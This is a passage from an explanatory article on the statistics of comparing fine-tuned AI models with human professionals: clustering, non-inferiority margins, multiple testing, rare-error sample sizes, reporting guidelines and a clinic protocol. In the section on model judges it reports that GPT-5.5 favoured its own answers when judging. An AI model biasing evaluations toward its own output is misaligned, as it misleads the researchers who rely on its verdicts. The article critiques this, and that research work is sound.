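A cluster is a group of judgements that share something, such as a text. Here m is the number of judgements in each cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two judgements from the same cluster. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, because the judgements are independent. If ρ is 1, all the judgements in a cluster are identical, so together they provide only as much information as one judgement. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements.

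In the fiction experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 270 expert judgements per question on the fine-tuned model's work, three for each pair and nine for each machine passage. The table shows the effect on the experts' 58% win rate for writing quality if ρ is 0.4.

| How the judgements are grouped | m | Design effect | Worth in independent judgements | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
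| Not grouped | 1 | 1.0 | 270 | 52% to 64% |
| By pair | 3 | 1.8 | 150 | 50% to 66% |
| By machine passage | 9 | 4.2 | 64 | 46% to 70% |

The judgements, when grouped by machine passage, are compatible with a modest human lead on quality. The result on style is more certain, because a win rate of 74% has an interval of about 63% to 85% even with only 64 independent judgements.

The true correlation may differ from 0.4. The experts' kappa of 0.67 suggests a higher correlation within pairs, while judgements that share only the machine passage are probably less correlated. If the correlation is 0.67 within pairs and 0.31 between pairs with the same machine passage, the average is 0.4. Chakrabarty and colleagues have published the individual judgements, so researchers can estimate these correlations.

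Adding raters soon helps little. With k clusters, the effective number of independent judgements cannot exceed k / ρ. For 30 passages and a ρ of 0.4, that limit is 75. Doubling the experts' judgements of each passage from nine to 18 would raise the effective number only from 64 to 69, while doubling the number of passages would raise it to 129. Extra raters help more when raters disagree, as the general readers did, because ρ is then lower.

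The same limit applies to professionals. If 30% of the variation in therapy scores comes from differences between therapists, sessions with Limbic's six therapists can provide no more information than 6 / 0.3 = 20 independent sessions, however many clients they see. A study needs more therapists to support a claim about therapists in general.

### Allowing for raters and tasks together

A mixed model is a regression that can allow for several kinds of clustering at once. For a choice between a model's work and a professional's, it might be

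log[p / (1 − p)] = β + u + v + w

where p is the probability that a particular rater prefers the model's work on a particular task. The average preference is β, which is zero if neither side is favoured. The other terms show how far this rater (u), this task (v) and this professional (w) shift the preference away from that average. The regression treats each of these shifts as a random draw from a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary. If results vary greatly between tasks, the interval for β widens, because a different set of tasks could have produced a different average.

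A mixed model can't make up for missing data. With only six therapists, for example, it could not reliably estimate how much therapists vary.

A better design reduces clustering by spreading the ratings over many questions and raters. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare unlabelled answers from four AI systems. The questions came from doctors who used one of those systems, OpenEvidence. The team collected 1,156 ratings on 620 questions, or about two per question and eight per physician.

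The team then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points, with an interval of 18.4 to 30.8. Resampling physicians instead of questions gave almost the same interval, 18.4 to 30.7. Clustering by question or by physician had little effect on the interval because there were so few ratings per question and per physician.

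### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A chemistry experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake weak evidence for proof of equality. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis*, fine-tuned Magistral Small, an open model from Mistral, to design molecules and plan how to make them. They left the original weights unchanged and trained added weights equal to about 0.1% of the model's size. Compared with the same model before fine-tuning, the share of chemically possible molecules rose from 50.6% to 97.4% and the share of workable synthesis plans rose from 26.6% to 74.4%, which is good evidence that fine-tuning helped.

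The comparison with people is weaker. Five chemists and pharmacists rated answers from the model and from professional medicinal chemists on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing the source of each answer. Three of the five specialised in regulation and quality assurance, so they may not have been ideal judges of a synthesis plan. Malikussaid and Nuha concluded from p-values above 0.4 that the model was "for all practical purposes, on par with human experts" on creativity and reasoning.

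A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Almost any model could have a high p-value against experts in a study with only a few answers from each side. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large the difference could be.

The 95% confidence interval can be estimated from the published figures. For creativity, the model trailed by 0.1 points with p = 0.576, which corresponds to 0.56 standard errors. The standard error is therefore about 0.1 / 0.56 = 0.18, and the interval is −0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or −0.45 to 0.25. This is approximate because the published scores are rounded and the calculation assumes the p-values were not corrected for multiple tests.

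A non-inferiority test checks whether the model could be unacceptably worse. Researchers first set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The model passes if the whole interval lies above minus that margin. The table uses two possible margins, 0.3 and 0.5 points.

| Quality | Model | Chemists | p-value | Approximate interval for the difference | Margin 0.3 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
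| Reasoning | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.421 | −0.34 to 0.14 | Fails | Passes |
| Creativity | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.576 | −0.45 to 0.25 | Fails | Passes |
| Scientific accuracy | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.042 | −0.79 to −0.01 | Fails | Fails |
| Feasibility of synthesis | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.038 | −0.78 to −0.02 | Fails | Fails |
| Overall usefulness | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.045 | −0.79 to −0.01 | Fails | Fails |

Whether the model passes on reasoning and creativity depends on the margin, so researchers should fix it before they see the data. Half a point seems too generous, because the study treats a gap of 0.4 on accuracy as a real shortfall. With a margin of 0.3, the "on par" claim fails on both qualities. This means the study was too small to rule out that the model is worse than the chemists, not that the model has been shown to be worse.

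A pass also doesn't mean the two sides are equal. With a one-point margin, the model would pass on scientific accuracy even though it was significantly worse. A claim of equivalence requires the whole interval to lie within the margin in both directions. Malikussaid and Nuha list an equivalence test among their methods but state no margin for the blinded comparison.

A good margin has a practical meaning, like the break-even threshold of 53 cents per customer at Wine Access. A clinic might base its margin on how much quality it would give up to answer patients a day sooner.

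The margin also determines the sample size. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of independent comparisons needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × s² / (margin − d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores, and d is how far the model truly trails. With a margin of 0.3, an s of 1 and no true shortfall, n is 87. If the model truly trails by 0.1, n rises to 196. Three raters per task with a ρ of 0.4 give a design effect of 1.8, so 196 independent comparisons require about 353 judgements, or 118 tasks.

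The chemistry study probably didn't adjust its p-values for clustering by evaluator. The evaluators preferred the chemists' answers 57% of the time (p = 0.021), and 250 to 300 independent choices with that split would give roughly the same p-value. Only five people made the choices, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Several criteria and a plan made in advance

Testing several qualities makes a false positive more likely. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01 for five. The Holm correction, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value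 that exceeds its threshold.

None of the chemists' three leads would remain significant under either correction, since the smallest p-value is 0.038. But a correction only requires stronger evidence of a difference. It adds no evidence that the model is as good as the chemists, so it should never be used to support a claim of equality. Feng and colleagues ran 20 tests in their main analysis, one for each of four systems on each of five qualities. OpenEvidence's leads had p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant with the threshold divided by 20.

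A claim that a model is non-inferior on every quality needs no correction for multiple tests, because the model has to pass all of them. But a good model may fail one by chance. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Ratings of different qualities usually rise and fall together, which improves these odds, but choosing one or two main criteria is still sensible.

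But a single overall criterion can hide a trade-off. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons with other models on empathy but 47.8% on safety. A version trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. GPT-5 judged these comparisons, not human raters, but the results still show why a therapy study should score safety separately.

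A preregistered plan should name the main criterion, the margin, the number of tasks, the analysis and the rules for excluding ratings. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, while Feng and colleagues excluded ratings made in less than 10 seconds. Either limit is reasonable, but researchers who wait until they have seen the results could choose the one that favours their hypothesis. Feng and colleagues also hid the systems' identities from the statistician who analysed the ratings, a safeguard that takes little effort.

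### Rare errors need their own sample

A sample large enough to compare average quality may be far too small to compare rates of dangerous errors. In automated and expert checks on 500 tasks, the fine-tuned chemistry model made stereochemical errors at a rate of 1.8%. In these errors, a molecule has the right atoms in the wrong spatial arrangement, which can make a drug inactive or toxic.

At that rate, a sample of 50 answers would contain no such error about 40% of the time. Researchers would need about 165 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they see none in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 answers without an error.

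Comparing error rates takes even more. Suppose professionals make a serious error in 1% of answers, and a clinic wants to rule out a rate above 2% for the model. Even if the model's true rate is also 1%, an 80% chance of success requires about

7.85 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,550

answers from each side. Few of the experiments with professionals come close to that number.

A cheaper approach is to add tasks on which serious errors are likely and report them separately. The chemistry model's synthesis plans were workable 96.3% of the time when they needed one or two steps, but only 36.5% when they needed nine or more. The average of 74.4% therefore depends on how many difficult molecules the test contained. For health advice, the additional cases might involve drug interactions, pregnancy or early signs of a stroke. The error rate on these cases doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use,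 but the cases can show which mistakes the model makes.

### Can language models replace expert raters?

Experts are expensive (Beikzadeh and colleagues paid their clinicians $300 an hour), so researchers are tempted to use language models as judges instead. Feng and colleagues tested this by having three leading models judge the same pairs of unlabelled answers that their physicians had.

They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Four systems form six pairs, so five qualities give 30 orderings. Assuming there were no ties, the counts in the last column follow from the published averages.

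| Judge | Average correlation with specialists | Orderings that matched, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |

GPT-5.5 matched the specialists less often than random ordering would on average, partly because it favoured its own answers, which the specialists had ranked last. Combining the judges did not solve the problem. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but their judgments showed larger differences between systems than the specialists' did.

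These correlations overstate some of the disagreement. The specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so reversing those two was not a serious mistake for a judge. The judges also had a simple prompt and little time to reason, and might have done better with a more detailed prompt and more time. The human ratings have weaknesses too, because OpenEvidence recruited and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of those it contacted completed the survey.

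Beikzadeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. Six licensed clinicians compared replies to 100 mental health questions, one from a small Mistral model and one from a fine-tuned version of it. GPT-5 judged the same replies in the roles of 50 different patients, and the majority vote counted as its judgement. Leaving out ties, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority in 71.6% of judgements about safety. A single clinician agreed with the majority of the other five 80.0% of the time. On overall preference, the agreement rates were 70.3% for GPT-5 and 65.5% for a single clinician.

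The 70.3% result for overall preference is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 chose the fine-tuned reply every time, and a rule that did the same without reading the replies would have matched that score. GPT-5 had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, so it was judging replies trained to match its own preferences. On safety, where its choices varied, it scored eight points lower than a clinician, although this gap is uncertain because there were at most 100 questions. The clinicians often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of only 0.18 on safety and 0.05 on overall preference.

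Both tests compared only AI systems, so neither shows whether a model judge would rate human professionals' work fairly. A judge that favours its own style might favour machine-written prose more generally. Model judges are useful for narrowing down versions of a system before experts see them, as in the marketing and sleep-coaching studies. Before using one for the final verdict, researchers should check it against experts on a sample that includes human work.

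### What the reporting guidelines require

Two guidelines from 2025 set out what health researchers should disclose. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items for medical studies that develop, fine-tune or evaluate language models. Researchers should report:

- the model's name and version, the prompts and settings, and the date on which they ran a closed model
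- the sources of the training and test data, and the dates of the oldest and newest texts
- the raters' qualifications, instructions and agreement with one another
- how they compared the model with people or other systems
- who funded the work, and any conflicts of interest

These rules would expose several problems described earlier, such as unqualified raters or a model that nobody can identify. But the checklist has no item on blinding the raters, testing whether the blinding worked, setting a margin, allowing for clustering or justifying the sample size. It requires a protocol and registration details only for studies in healthcare settings, so a laboratory comparison of a model with doctors could omit both and still comply.

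The other guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025), Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it after reviewing 137 such studies. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. CHART's 12 items cover the model, the prompts, the queries, the standard for a correct answer, the evaluation, the sample size, the analysis and the protocol. Huo and colleagues say the sample size includes the number of independent chatbot responses, but that doesn't establish how many professionals a comparison needs. CHART doesn't apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time.

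Both are rules for reporting, so a badly designed study can comply by describing its faults accurately. Neither covers fiction or marketing. According to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, six journals published CHART simultaneously. Publication doesn't ensure that researchers follow a guideline, however. Only one of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* mentioned a guideline for language model research, TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 kidney-medicine studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that details of data and prompts were often missing. Some of these studies may predate the guidelines.

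### A protocol for a small clinic

Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned a model on its past replies to patients and wants to know whether the model's replies are as good as its clinicians'. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one main criterion, such as medical quality from 1 to 5, and a margin, such as 0.3 points. Decide separately what counts as a serious error.
2. Draw 150 recent messages at random and keep them out of the training data. Add a separate set of high-risk messages. The formula above requires about 120 ordinary messages if the model truly trails by 0.1, and the other 30 allow for a slight similarity between replies by the same clinician.
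3. Have 40 clinicians answer the ordinary messages, no more than four each. Give them and the model the same patient information, instructions and target length, and record how long the clinicians take.
4. Have the untuned model answer the same messages with the best prompt available, to show what fine-tuning adds.
5. Recruit outside physicians as raters, with three for each message. Ask them about quality and then about specific harms. Ask patients whether the replies are clear and what they would do next.
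6. Remove names and other obvious clues, put the replies in random order, and have raters guess the source only after they have submitted their scores.
7. Register the plan, the model version and the rules for exclusions before anyone rates a reply.
8. Analyse the scores with a mixed model that allows for raters, messages and clinicians, and compare the interval with the margin. List every serious error, whatever the average score.
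9. Publish the prompts, ratings and analysis code, along with any replies that can be shared without identifying a patient.
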